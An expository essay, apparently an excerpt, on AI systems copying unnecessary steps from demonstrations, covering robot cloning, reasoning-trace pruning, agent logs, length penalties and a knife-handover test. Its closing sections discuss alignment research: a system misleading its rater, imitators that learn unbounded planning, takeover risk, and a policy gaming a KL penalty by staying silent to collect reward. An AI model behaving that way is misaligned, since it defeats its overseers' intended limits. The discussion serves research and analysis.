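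The evidence on overimitation is indirect as well, because the benchmark doesn't add irrelevant actions to the human videos. Its success rates depend on whether the robot completes the task, so a robot that also tapped the table would score the same. When the scene is identical to the video, the robot is supposed to move similarly, and human judges who rate the quality of imitation might give it credit for a useless tap. Adding a tap to half of the videos and counting how often each model repeats it would turn the benchmark into a test of overimitation.

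### Imitation that emerges from reward

Training on reward can also create imitation. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) trained an agent to move around a simulated world with several coloured spheres. The agent gained a point for each sphere it entered in the right order and lost a point for each wrong one. The order changed every episode, and the agent could learn it only by guessing or by watching a scripted expert that was present some of the time. The agent got no reward for copying the expert, although an additional loss trained it to keep track of the expert's position.

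The agent learned to follow the expert and to repeat the route after the expert had disappeared. Each task had two equally good routes, one the reverse of the other. In 1,000 trials, every correct circuit the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown. But when the expert demonstrated a wrong route and then left, the agent repeated that route too, even though it lost points. In an earlier version of the work, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the agent also kept following an expert that switched from a correct route to a wrong one.

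These examples show that a policy trained on reward can still copy actions that earn no reward or are even harmful. They come from plots of individual episodes, so they don't show how often the agent copied mistakes. Bhoopchand and colleagues explain that the agent had met only near-perfect experts during training, so copying had always worked and the agent had no reason to learn when to stop. They suggest training with experts of varying quality, including some who pursue different goals.

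Similarly, suppose a robot can't tell whether a harmless step in a demonstration is necessary. Copying the step lowers its reward by 0.01 because of the time taken, while leaving out a necessary step lowers it by 1 because the task fails. Copying is then better whenever the step has more than a 1% chance of being necessary. A robot that maximises its reward could therefore copy many useless steps, even with a penalty for wasted time, until it has tried leaving them out.

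The 2022 paper also proves that reward alone can't teach an agent to imitate if the agent can see everything that affects its reward and learns a separate value for each situation. In that case, the expert's behaviour gives it no useful information. Imitation can arise when the expert knows something the agent can't see, or when the agent is a neural network that treats similar situations alike. A robot that learned to imitate from reward might resemble Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees, which mostly dropped useless actions when they could see inside the box.

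In a small world without obstacles, the DeepMind agent eventually stopped depending on the expert and learned to find the right order by experiment. It then followed the route more efficiently than the expert, which always passed through the centre of each sphere even though touching the edge was enough. This is a small, direct example of reward removing an unnecessary part of a demonstrated behaviour. When the researchers kept making the worlds harder during training, the agent continued to rely on the expert.

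Leibo, Köster and colleagues (2022) argue in *What is the simplest model that can account for high-fidelity imitation?* that trial-and-error learning in the right environment can produce copying that serves a practical purpose and even the faithful copying of rituals, without explicit reasoning about why the demonstrator acted. Their commentary is an argument about how such imitation could arise, which is weaker evidence than a measured copying rate.

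The formula for reward with a penalty shows one way that a reward meant to remove the box robot's tap could make it more common. Suppose that people decide whether each run counts as a success, and that some of them reject runs without the customary tap. If skipping the tap lowers the reward by 0.5 on average and performing it lowers the reward by 0.1, the reward favours tapping by 0.4. At β = 0.25, this raises the tapping rate from 80% to 95%. An engineer can check for this before training by scoring matched runs with and without the tap. If the runs with a tap score at least as well, the reward does not favour dropping it.

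## Unnecessary steps copied by language models

Language models can overimitate when they write. Developers often train them on worked solutions or on agent logs, which are records of a model using software tools to search the web or edit code. This supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning over text. The situation is everything written so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of one. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses the cloning loss, summed over the tokens of each solution. If 80% of the solutions end with a pointless check, this loss is lowest for a model that adds one 80% of the time.

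An unnecessary step in text may be a restatement of the question, a second check of a confirmed result, or a tool call that returns nothing new. In a coding agent's log from *TraceLite* (2026), for example, two different commands return the same list of changes to the code. *CARE-PO* (2026) examined 221 logs of two models answering research questions and found that 83% contained a call that could be deleted or merged with its neighbour. Across all the logs, 68% of calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer. These figures don't show whether the models learned the unnecessary calls by copying.

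### A deletion test on a worked solution

Suppose a model must work out what Ana spends on 4 pens at $3 each and 2 notebooks at $5 each. It writes:

1. We need the total cost of the pens and the notebooks.
2. The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars.
3. The notebooks cost 2 × 5 = 10 dollars.
4. The total is 12 + 10 = 22 dollars.
5. Check: 10 + 12 = 22, so the total is right.

To apply the deletion test, an engineer removes one step, lets the model continue from the shortened text, and checks whether the final answer is still 22. Steps 1 and 5 look most likely to be unnecessary, since step 1 repeats the question and step 5 repeats the sum. Without step 2, the model has to multiply 4 by 3 while writing step 4. A strong model can probably do that but a weak one may not be able to, so whether a step is necessary can depend on the model.

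Even steps 1 and 5 might help. A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer solution gives it more computation before it produces an answer. Anything it writes also becomes input for later tokens, so a restatement could make the next step easier to compute even though it contains no new information. A check might correct only one answer in a hundred, so the engineer has to repeat the test on many problems.

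*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) did something similar while models were running. Its method uses records of earlier checks to predict when another check is unlikely to help, and suppresses those checks. This shortened the models' reasoning by about 9% on average. Accuracy rose by 0.48 percentage points for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 0.57 points for one with 32 billion. These gains are small, but they suggest that most of the suppressed checks were unnecessary. The method did not suppress passages where a model reconsidered its approach.

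A step that is unnecessary when the model runs can still be useful in its training data. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that when reasoning models reflect on an answer they have already reached, they usually leave it unchanged. It then fine-tuned models on solutions cut off after different numbers of reflections. Models trained on more reflections wrote longer solutions, as cloning predicts, but were also more accurate. This may be because each reflection derives the answer again, so the model sees more ways of reaching it.

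*OpenThoughts* (2025) also calls self-reflection essential, based on an experiment that stripped it from the training solutions. But this edit shortened the average solution from 11,600 tokens to 300, a 97% cut that must have removed much more than unnecessary reflection. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether any particular reflection was needed.

### Training on shortened solutions

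In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, an early experiment on shortening solutions, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) first trained Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) on full solutions labelled with their number of steps. They then asked each model for solutions with fewer steps, added the correct ones to the full solutions and retrained, repeating this five times. Finally, they trained a fresh model on the mixture without step labels, so that the model itself determined the number of steps.

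One task was algebra with unfamiliar symbols in place of the usual letters and operators. For phi-3-mini, the results were:

| Training solutions | Familiar problems: steps | Accuracy | Longer problems: steps | Accuracy | Hardest problems: steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full only | 3.19 | 99.6% | 6.16 | 98.0% | 10.01 | 4.1% |
| Full and shortened | 2.75 | 99.9% | 5.60 | 99.0% | 7.98 | 11.1% |
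| Shortened only | 1.94 | 98.7% | 4.97 | 93.7% | 7.44 | 7.9% |

Models trained on full solutions wrote the most steps, those trained on shortened solutions wrote the fewest, and those trained on a mixture fell in between. Training only on shortened solutions lowered accuracy on the longer problems by more than four points, so some of the extra steps in the full solutions were useful there.

Most of the skipped steps were useful at first. When Llama 2 first tried to leave out one algebra step, only 8% of its answers were correct. After several rounds of training on its own correct attempts, more than 90% were correct, so this model no longer needed the step. A model trained only on full solutions would be under little pressure to drop the step even after it could do without it, much like the calculator user in Gao's argument.

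Another task did contain useless steps. The model had to follow a list of turns and give the final direction. Some adjacent turns cancelled out, such as right then left, much like turning the box round and back again. The researchers removed some of these pairs and added the edited solutions to the training data. This reduced Llama 2's average from 7.01 steps to 6.28 on familiar problems, with almost no change in accuracy.

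In another test by Liu and colleagues, a model that had learned to skip steps on two tasks mostly did not skip them on a third, for which it had seen only full solutions. The average number of steps went from 2.65 to 2.71 for algebra, from 2.86 to 2.59 for addition and from 7.01 to 6.98 for directions. Liu and colleagues emphasise that accuracy often improved on the third task, but the step counts suggest that the habit of writing full solutions is learned separately for each task. Similarly, the children in Lyons's study learned to identify silly steps on familiar containers but then copied such steps on new objects.

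Gains were also smaller on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. On problems whose reference solutions had at most four steps, the model's solutions shortened from an average of 4.23 steps to 4.08, and accuracy fell from 79.9% to 78.4%. The shortened solutions often contained errors.

Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, prune solutions more selectively than earlier work. They repeatedly delete the token whose removal least reduces a model's probability of producing the remaining working and the answer. This tends to keep equations and delete pronouns and other references early. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on the pruned solutions wrote proportionally shorter ones and were more accurate than models trained on solutions cut to the same length by other methods. Accuracy still rose smoothly as more of each solution was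 kept, so the deleted tokens were less important on average but not all useless.

Xu and Zhou (2026), in *STOP*, had models with 7 and 8 billion parameters write solutions, pruned the redundant parts and trained the models on the pruned versions. The models then used 19% to 42% fewer tokens on three sets of maths problems and largely kept their accuracy. Pruning a model's own solutions changed its behaviour much less than pruning guided by a teacher model, which is an advantage if the aim is to remove only particular steps.

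Cutting reasoning off at a fixed length in the training data can do more harm than removing it entirely. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a model to use websites by imitating a stronger model, whose blocks of reasoning averaged about 1,000 characters. The trained model succeeded on 41.5% of tasks when its training data included the full reasoning and 33.6% when it included none. Cutting each block off after 500 characters reduced success to 31.0%, and cutting it off after 250 reduced it to 26.8%. The researchers suggest that the model learned to stop in mid-thought. The break was an editing artefact that the model could copy, like the 3-centimetre finger jump in an edited robot recording.

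### Pruning agent logs

Agent logs make it easier to see which steps matter, because later steps often use a name, number or web address that an earlier tool call returned. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to mark these links in logs of an agent answering questions about images. The paper's mildest edit deletes any tool call whose result nothing later uses, then repeats the check, because deleting one call can leave an earlier call's result unused. Repeating the check removes chains of useless calls that testing one call at a time would miss.

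The team fine-tuned a model with 30 billion parameters on 6,196 logs, with and without this edit. On four sets of test questions, the edit reduced the trained agent's average number of messages from 23.9 to 15.9, while accuracy rose from 48.4% to 50.0%. The gain in accuracy may be due to chance, since the sets had only about 1,100 questions in total, but there was no sign of a loss.

In a cruder edit, a language model labeled each round of a log "keep" or "remove". Among the training logs compared, this edit reduced length by 29%, versus 18% for the mild edit. Yet the resulting agent used 27.3 messages, more than the agent trained on unedited logs, and its accuracy fell to 44.3%. Removing a search whose result the answer still cites can teach an agent to cite sources it never found.

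Copying alone doesn't explain these message counts. The mild edit cut the agent's messages by 34%, almost twice the cut in the edited logs, and the blunt edit increased them. Before any fine-tuning, the model averaged 41.7 messages, so it already tended to make too many calls. Some runs also looped until they reached a limit of 128 rounds, and a change in the number of such runs can change the average a lot.

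Deleting every failed search also removes every example in the logs of what to do after a failure. Those searches contribute nothing to the answer, but the agent couldn't have known in advance that they would fail. An engineer who trains an agent on the edited logs should therefore test it on questions where the obvious first search returns nothing.

### Planting false starts

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, came close to planting useless actions at a known rate. They generated maths problems with a program and inserted false starts into the solutions. Each false start names a quantity that can't be calculated yet, then cancels it with a marker. Deleting the false start leaves a complete, correct solution.

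At a planted rate of r, each sentence has a probability r of a false start before it, a probability r² of at least two, and so on. The average number per sentence is

r / (1 − r)

which is 0.25 when r is 20% and 1 when r is 50%. A solution of 12 sentences would therefore contain an average of 3 false starts at the lower rate and 12 at the higher one. The trained models produced fewer than 0.3 per problem at the lower rate and about 2 to 4 at the higher one, even on long problems. They had copied far fewer than they were shown.

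This seems to contradict the prediction that a cloned policy matches its demonstrators, probably because of how the models choose their words. Suppose two quantities could correctly come next and eight could not. At a planted error rate of 50%, each correct option has a probability of about 25% and each wrong one about 6%. A model that favours the most likely option will nearly always pick a correct one, as Ye and colleagues point out. The same effect explains the robot that never tapped because its demonstrators tapped in three different places. A false start that always used the same words would be a harder test, because picking the most likely option could then reproduce it.

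The false starts also improved accuracy. On one set of the hardest medium-length problems, accuracy rose from 78% to 94% when the planted rate was 50%, with the same total amount of training text. The models had learned how to recover from a mistake, which error-free solutions contain no examples of. Lightly fine-tuning a model already trained on error-free solutions did not produce this benefit.

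Ye and colleagues also tried leaving the false starts in the text but excluding them from the loss, so the model was never trained to produce them. At the 50% rate, the model then wrote fewer false starts. An engineer could do the same with the box by keeping the taps in the recordings but not training the policy to predict them. The policy would still learn what to do after a tap. For the untouched lid, it would learn only from the 20% of recordings in which people lifted straight away, so if everyone tapped, it would have no examples of what to do first.

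Language models can also copy the wording of a correction without correcting the error. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a fifth of the worked solutions used to train three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Each error was followed by a statement that the step was wrong and then the correct step. On multiplication problems, one model flagged planted errors every time and fixed them 99% of the time. It flagged errors of the kind that models make by themselves 78% of the time but fixed them only 40% of the time, and sometimes wrote the same error again. Wu and colleagues did not count how often the models "corrected" steps that were already right, which would have measured overimitation directly.

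### Rewarding shorter solutions

Language models can learn to write long-winded solutions without copying them from demonstrations. Developers often train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, by reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the working gets longer during this training, and that a smaller model trained to imitate the resulting model can inherit the unnecessary parts.

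*When2Think* (2026) compared versions of the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo-3 models on maths problems. At both sizes, the versions trained by reinforcement learning used more tokens than those trained by imitation alone. The paper attributes this to imitation training on concise solutions and a reward that put no limit on length. The reward-and-penalty formula also predicts this difference, because under such a reward a useless check does not reduce the reward, and a check that occasionally helps raises the average reward.

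The simplest remedy is to charge for length. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common version, in which a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct answer of l tokens earns

R = 1 − γl

where γ is the price of a token. Suppose γ is 0.0001 and the model has written 1,000 tokens. If it would already be right 90% of the time, a check of 200 more tokens pays only if it raises that figure by at least 2 percentage points. If it would be right only 30% of the time, a gain of 0.7 points is enough, because wrong answers earn nothing whatever their length. The reward therefore removes many useless checks, but it also removes some that would have corrected an error.

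*Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply combining the two rewards often lowers accuracy, partly because the penalty doesn't suit each problem's difficulty. *CARE-PO* tries to avoid this with a reference budget for tool calls that reflects task difficulty.

The loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. *DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, uses a crude penalty that cuts off solutions at a length limit. Combined with an improved training procedure, this shortened outputs by more than 70% and gave higher accuracy than earlier methods. *DLER* attributes the usual loss to poor optimisation, not to the simplicity of the penalty.

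How much reasoning a model can safely cut depends on the model and the problem. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model could still answer GSM8K problems correctly with 90% less reasoning, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model shortened its reasoning much less. Accuracy collapsed once answers were shorter than the minimum a model needed.

Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that, in three models trained with penalties of different strengths, accuracy was not highest for the longest outputs. With longer reasoning, a model's most common answer over many attempts at a question was more often correct, but its individual answers varied more. Beyond some length, the extra variation outweighed the improvement. A developer who takes a majority vote over many answers may therefore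 want longer reasoning than one who uses a single answer.

A shorter solution may not contain a smaller share of useless steps, since a model can save tokens by writing every step more tersely. *ChainPrune* (2026) reports this problem with methods that target token counts. Its own method merges steps with the same meaning across several solutions to a problem, then trains the model to prefer paths without repetition. Token counts fell by 28% and redundant steps by 66%, with no reported loss of accuracy. A language model counted the redundant steps, with human verification.

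### Model size and copied steps

No study appears to have measured how model size affects how often models copy known redundant steps from their training data, though several come close. *CARE-PO* found removable calls in 85.7% of logs from a 9-billion-parameter model and 80.2% of logs from a 27-billion-parameter model. With just over 100 logs per model, that difference could easily be due to chance. The models also weren't imitating a known set of demonstrations.

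*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on shorter and longer solutions to 1,000 questions and found that longer solutions made small models less efficient. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the longer solutions, repetition caused more than 60% of wrong answers. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a similar problem in a 3-billion-parameter model, which became verbose and sometimes never stopped writing after ordinary fine-tuning. Training it to match a teacher model's probabilities for each token, instead of only the tokens the teacher had chosen, reduced the problem. Those probabilities show how often the teacher would choose each token, which a single demonstration does not.

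*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) provides the clearest evidence on model size. It measured how often models got stuck repeating themselves. At low temperature, larger, more expressive models looped less, and small models trained to imitate larger ones could loop far more than their teachers. One with 1.5 billion parameters looped 30% of the time. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly wouldn't loop substantially more than the teacher, so these students amplified the looping. But a loop is a failure to move on, which is different from copying a redundant check that the teacher made once.

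A direct test would be fairly easy to run with the synthetic problems that Ye and colleagues built. Researchers could train models of several sizes on solutions with the same planted false starts, add a useless sentence with fixed wording to half of the solutions, and sample from the models at a temperature of 1. Comparing how often each model wrote the sentence on training problems and on new ones would distinguish overfitting from accurate copying, as in the box task.

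## Deciding whether an action that looks unnecessary should be kept

Every remedy described so far depends on the engineer being right that the action is unnecessary. The deletion test can get this wrong if the list of aims leaves out a purpose, such as safety or courtesy, or if the harm from removing the action is rare or slow to appear. For example, a robot that stops before each doorway would seem to waste time in a hundred trials in which nobody came the other way, even though stopping could prevent a collision when someone does.

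### Food processing with a hidden benefit

Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology, argues that people often benefit from steps they can't explain. His best-known example is the preparation of manioc (cassava), a root crop that in some varieties releases poisonous cyanide. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* quotes it from his book *The Secret of Our Success*. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them. The process takes about a quarter of their day.

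Boiling bitter cassava removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness. Henrich imagines a mother who thinks the traditional procedure has no other purpose, so she only boils the cassava and drops the steps that seem unnecessary. Her food would taste fine and she would have more time for her children, but years later her family would develop chronic cyanide poisoning, which can paralyse the legs. In effect, she ran a deletion test that measured only taste and ended before the poisoning appeared. Henrich calls steps like the ones she dropped causally opaque, meaning that an individual can't readily work out what they do or how they depend on each other.

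He also offers a historical test, quoted in The Scholar's Stage's *tradition is smarter than you are*. In the early seventeenth century, the Portuguese took manioc to West Africa without the Amazonian methods for processing it. The crop spread across the continent, where chronic poisoning is still a serious health problem. Some African groups have developed effective processing methods, but these are spreading slowly.

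Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the Tukanoans follow the procedure on faith. The laborious early steps have obvious benefits, since they make the food less bitter and prevent violent illness. The final step only requires waiting. Mercier and Morin asked Darna Dufour, who had led most of the primary research on Tukanoan manioc, whether waiting changes the taste. She replied that it improves fermentation, which gives the bread a sourdough flavour and a texture people prefer. Mercier and Morin accept that the Tukanoans may have acquired this preference because they already made bread that way, and suggest testing whether people from other cultures share it.

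The forum post *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures* argues that people could have worked out the whole process by experiment, because poisoning can cause dizziness and vomiting within four to six hours. These early symptoms explain why people would process manioc at all, but not why they would keep processing it after the symptoms had gone, which is what puzzles Henrich.

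On either account, a test that measured only bitterness and immediate sickness would have wrongly classed the two-day wait as unnecessary. If Dufour is right about the taste, an engineer could have learned the aim that the test left out by asking the cooks. If people wait just because their elders did, only a very long trial would have revealed the health benefit.

Henrich's argument supports long-standing habits more than recent ones, because it relies on people copying healthier and more successful neighbours over many generations, so that useful practices spread. A lid tap that a few robot operators picked up last month has no such history, while a rule that kitchen workers have followed for decades might. Even old traditions can persist by chance, and The Scholar's Stage points out that we can't tell which ones did.

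### What a robot copies when it can't copy everything

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to do what people intend, have a different reason to value imitation. A system that does only what its user would do seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Paul Christiano finds this idea appealing but argues in *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, that it fails when the system can't match the person exactly.

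In one example, a person stacks blocks successfully in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. A robot can knock the pile over just as the person does, but it needs ten seconds to stack the blocks. The person never stacks that slowly but sometimes knocks the pile over, so by many natural measures of resemblance, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the pile over in every trial.

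The example applies most directly to training that compares what the robot visibly does with what the person did. Behaviour cloning compares commands, so a cloned robot would more likely attempt the three-second stack and do it badly. In both cases, training the robot to resemble the person doesn't determine which mistakes are acceptable. This makes useless habits harder to remove, because they are often easy to copy. For example, a robot that can tap a lid exactly as people do, but can lift it only slowly, gets full credit for the tap and none for the lift.

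Christiano's fallback is maximisation, in which the system could either infer what the person wants and pursue it, or maximise a rater's score for how well it reproduces the intended behaviour. He considers this sensible but wants to avoid its dangers. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he notes that a system may be able to manipulate its user even if it can't imitate them, and such a system might earn a high score by misleading the rater. A simpler danger with everyday habits is that the system may drop a safety check to save time if the score omits safety.

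He proposes, as a compromise, that the demonstrator should do the task in a way the learner can copy. He describes a game with a person called Hugh, a learning system called Arthur, and a second system, Eva, that tries to tell them apart. Hugh must always complete the task but otherwise tries to pass for Arthur, while Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. In the block example, Hugh would start stacking slowly, so Arthur could succeed by copying him.

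*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives a video-game example. The person sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do, so Eva learns that anyone who collects a star is human. A learner that keeps chasing stars may score very little, even if it could score well another way. So the person stops collecting stars and finds another way to score.

The method works only if Hugh and Arthur can do the task in ways that Eva can't tell apart. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, they have no shared way of moving. Hugh also has to understand which of his actions let Eva identify him, which may take a lot of work or help from other AI systems.

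Meeting halfway would not remove the lid tap, because Arthur can copy it and so it doesn't help Eva tell him from a person. But the method could remove a useful action. Suppose people check a latch by touch and the robot has no touch sensor. The check distinguishes them from the robot, so they have a reason to stop doing it unless they regard it as part of the task. The method favors actions the learner can copy, whether or not they are necessary.

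### Whether imitation is safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue against the claim that imitation learning could lead to human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they had. An AI system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and an advanced imitator should be a good one. They consider such imitators far less dangerous than systems trained to plan over the long term as competently as possible.

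In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argued that people may have wanted to take control but been unable to, so their past behavior is weak evidence of what an imitator with greater powers would do. Another said that some people do want mass death, and somebody could train a system to imitate them. The first objection also applies to ordinary robots. If the controls limited the arm's speed, the recordings aren't evidence that the operators would have moved it slowly without the limit.

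David Krueger had raised a different worry in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People plan, so a flexible model trained to imitate their decisions may learn to plan too, but it probably won't learn exactly the same process. For example, a person might plan only a short way ahead, while the model learns to plan without that limit. The model could then pursue dangerous intermediate goals that the person would not. Krueger was quite uncertain how serious this is. He noted that small errors in imitation might be harmless, and that developers could choose models that are unlikely to plan.

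Cohen and Hutter reply that human planning looks very different from planning that pursues a goal by any means. A good learner should detect the difference, because a model that treats people as perfect planners would predict the training data badly. They add that even if an imitator contains a planning component, it uses that component to predict what a person would do, and there is no evidence so far that it would carry out plans of its own.

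Unnecessary actions in the demonstrations strengthen this reply. A perfect planner that wanted only to open the box would never tap the lid, so each recorded tap is evidence that the demonstrators were not perfect planners. Cohen and Hutter concede that their reply would not apply to a dataset containing only optimal actions, though they doubt that anyone could build one. Removing every unnecessary action brings a dataset slightly closer to that. This is hardly a reason to keep the tap when training a robot to open boxes. It might matter more for a general system trained on years of human decisions, but neither side offers an experiment.

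### Penalties for leaving a cloned policy

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that penalizing an RL policy for diverging from a cloned one protects less than it seems to, because the penalty measures distance from a prediction of what the demonstrator would do rather than from what the demonstrator would actually do.

In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor can't rule out actions that the person it imitates would never take. Suppose it gives one of these actions a probability of 1%. A policy that always takes this action incurs a penalty of log 100, or 4.6 nats. If the penalty were measured against the person's actual behaviour, it would be infinite. The team proves that, for an idealised predictor that favours simple explanations, a policy can wait for a simple event that has never happened before and then pursue reward almost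 without restraint, at a modest total penalty. The penalty needed to do this grows extremely slowly as training data increases.

They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model. A policy played a teacher in a chat and earned reward when the student, played by Mixtral, replied in a positive tone. A penalty limited the policy's departure from Mixtral's own predictions to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The policy learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. The first few silences used up most of the limit, but Mixtral then predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little to the penalty.

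A departure of 10 nats means behaviour that Mixtral would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that real teachers fall silent like this even that often. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred plain Mixtral to the 10-nat policies 85% of the time and to the 20-nat policies 89% of the time. The results come from only six trained policies, after the team discarded a seventh that had learned poorly. They also don't test the claim that the best-rewarded policies are usually simple.

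For a robot's habits, the main problem is that the penalty depends on how common an action is, not on why people do it. If the clone taps 80% of lids, never tapping adds a penalty of 1.6 nats per lid. If it pauses before 99% of knife handovers, never pausing adds 4.6 nats per handover, whether the pause prevents injuries or does nothing. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the clone might give the pause a probability of only 50%, even though every demonstrator would have paused there. Skipping the pause would then add only 0.7 nats, so the penalty gives less protection in unfamiliar settings, which are also the ones the engineer knows least about.

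The penalty can also be too strong. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) shows that as a cloned policy's actions become less varied, the penalty for departing from it can grow so large that learning slows or fails. For two policies whose actions are normally distributed with the same variance σ², the penalty is d²/(2σ²), where d is the distance between their mean actions. Shifting the mean by 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 5 nats at 0.001. A useless detour can therefore be hard to unlearn if the clone's actions vary little along it.

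Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious predictor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. Suppose three plausible models put the chance of a pause at 100%, 70% and 50%. Skipping the pause then gets 0%, pausing gets 50%, and the remaining 50% goes to asking a person for help. A policy whose penalty for diverging from this predictor is finite can never skip the pause by itself.

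This would keep a safety check, but it would also keep a useless habit if one plausible model predicts that people always do it. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a predictor for a large model. It is still a good idea for the engineer to ask the demonstrators, before training, whether the action is necessary.

### Testing a pause before handing over a knife

Suppose a robot hands kitchen knives to people. In the demonstrations, operators offer the knife handle-first, hold it still for about a second, and then open the gripper. The trained policy does the same, and an engineer wants to know whether to remove the pause.

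The engineer should first list the aims, including those of people who didn't commission the robot. In a knife handover, the recipient should know when to take the knife and should get it quickly, without being cut or frightened. Nobody should drop it, and a child nearby should be safe. Each aim needs a measurement, such as the distance between blade and skin or whether the recipient's fingers have closed before the gripper opens.

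The next step is to run the policy with and without the pause, in random order, using a blunt replica. Suppose the blade never touches anyone in 300 handovers without the pause. When a harm doesn't occur in n trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Here that upper limit is 1%, or a possible injury every two days at 50 handovers a day.

Counting near misses gives the engineer more evidence than counting injuries alone. Suppose the gripper opens before the recipient's fingers have closed in 12 of 300 handovers without the pause, but in only 2 of 300 with it. The pause then probably has a purpose, even if none of the early releases would have hurt anyone. The tests should also include unusual cases, such as a recipient who is looking away or has wet hands.

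Some harms take time to develop. Recipients may watch a new robot closely but stop paying attention after a month, so the same people should use it for several weeks.

The engineer should then ask several operators, separately, why they pause. Their answers may be unreliable, so it helps to check each one against the recordings. When Henrich asked women in Fiji why they avoid certain fish during pregnancy, the women agreed closely on which fish to avoid, but their reasons varied widely and some seemed invented on the spot.

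| Possible reason for the pause | What the recordings would show | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's video was delayed | Longer pauses when the delay was longer | Remove the pause if the trials reveal no harm |
| The recipient wasn't ready | Pauses that end just after the recipient takes hold | Keep it |
| The knife was still swaying | Pauses that end when the knife is steady | Keep it, or approach more slowly |
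| Habit or a workplace rule | Pauses of about the same length every time | Ask who made the rule, and keep the pause if the trials can't rule out a serious harm |

How much testing is enough depends on what is at stake. Suppose removing an action saves c seconds per run, and the engineer judges the possible harm to be as bad as losing H seconds. Removal is worthwhile only if it adds a risk of less than c/H per run. To show this at 95% confidence takes about

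3H/c

trials in which the harm never occurs, assuming that it never occurs with the action in place either.

Removing the lid tap might at worst cause a failed lift that takes 10 seconds to repeat. The tap takes half a second, so 60 trials without a failure are enough to justify removing it. The knife pause takes one second. Even if the engineer counted a cut as no worse than 10 hours of delay, removing the pause would require 108,000 trials without a cut. Few laboratories could run that many, so the pause should stay.

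The policy may still have copied the length of the pause without learning to wait for the recipient's pull. To find out, the engineer can ask recipients to wait three seconds before taking the replica. If the robot still lets go after one second, the engineer should make the gripper open only when it senses the pull, and repeat the trials.
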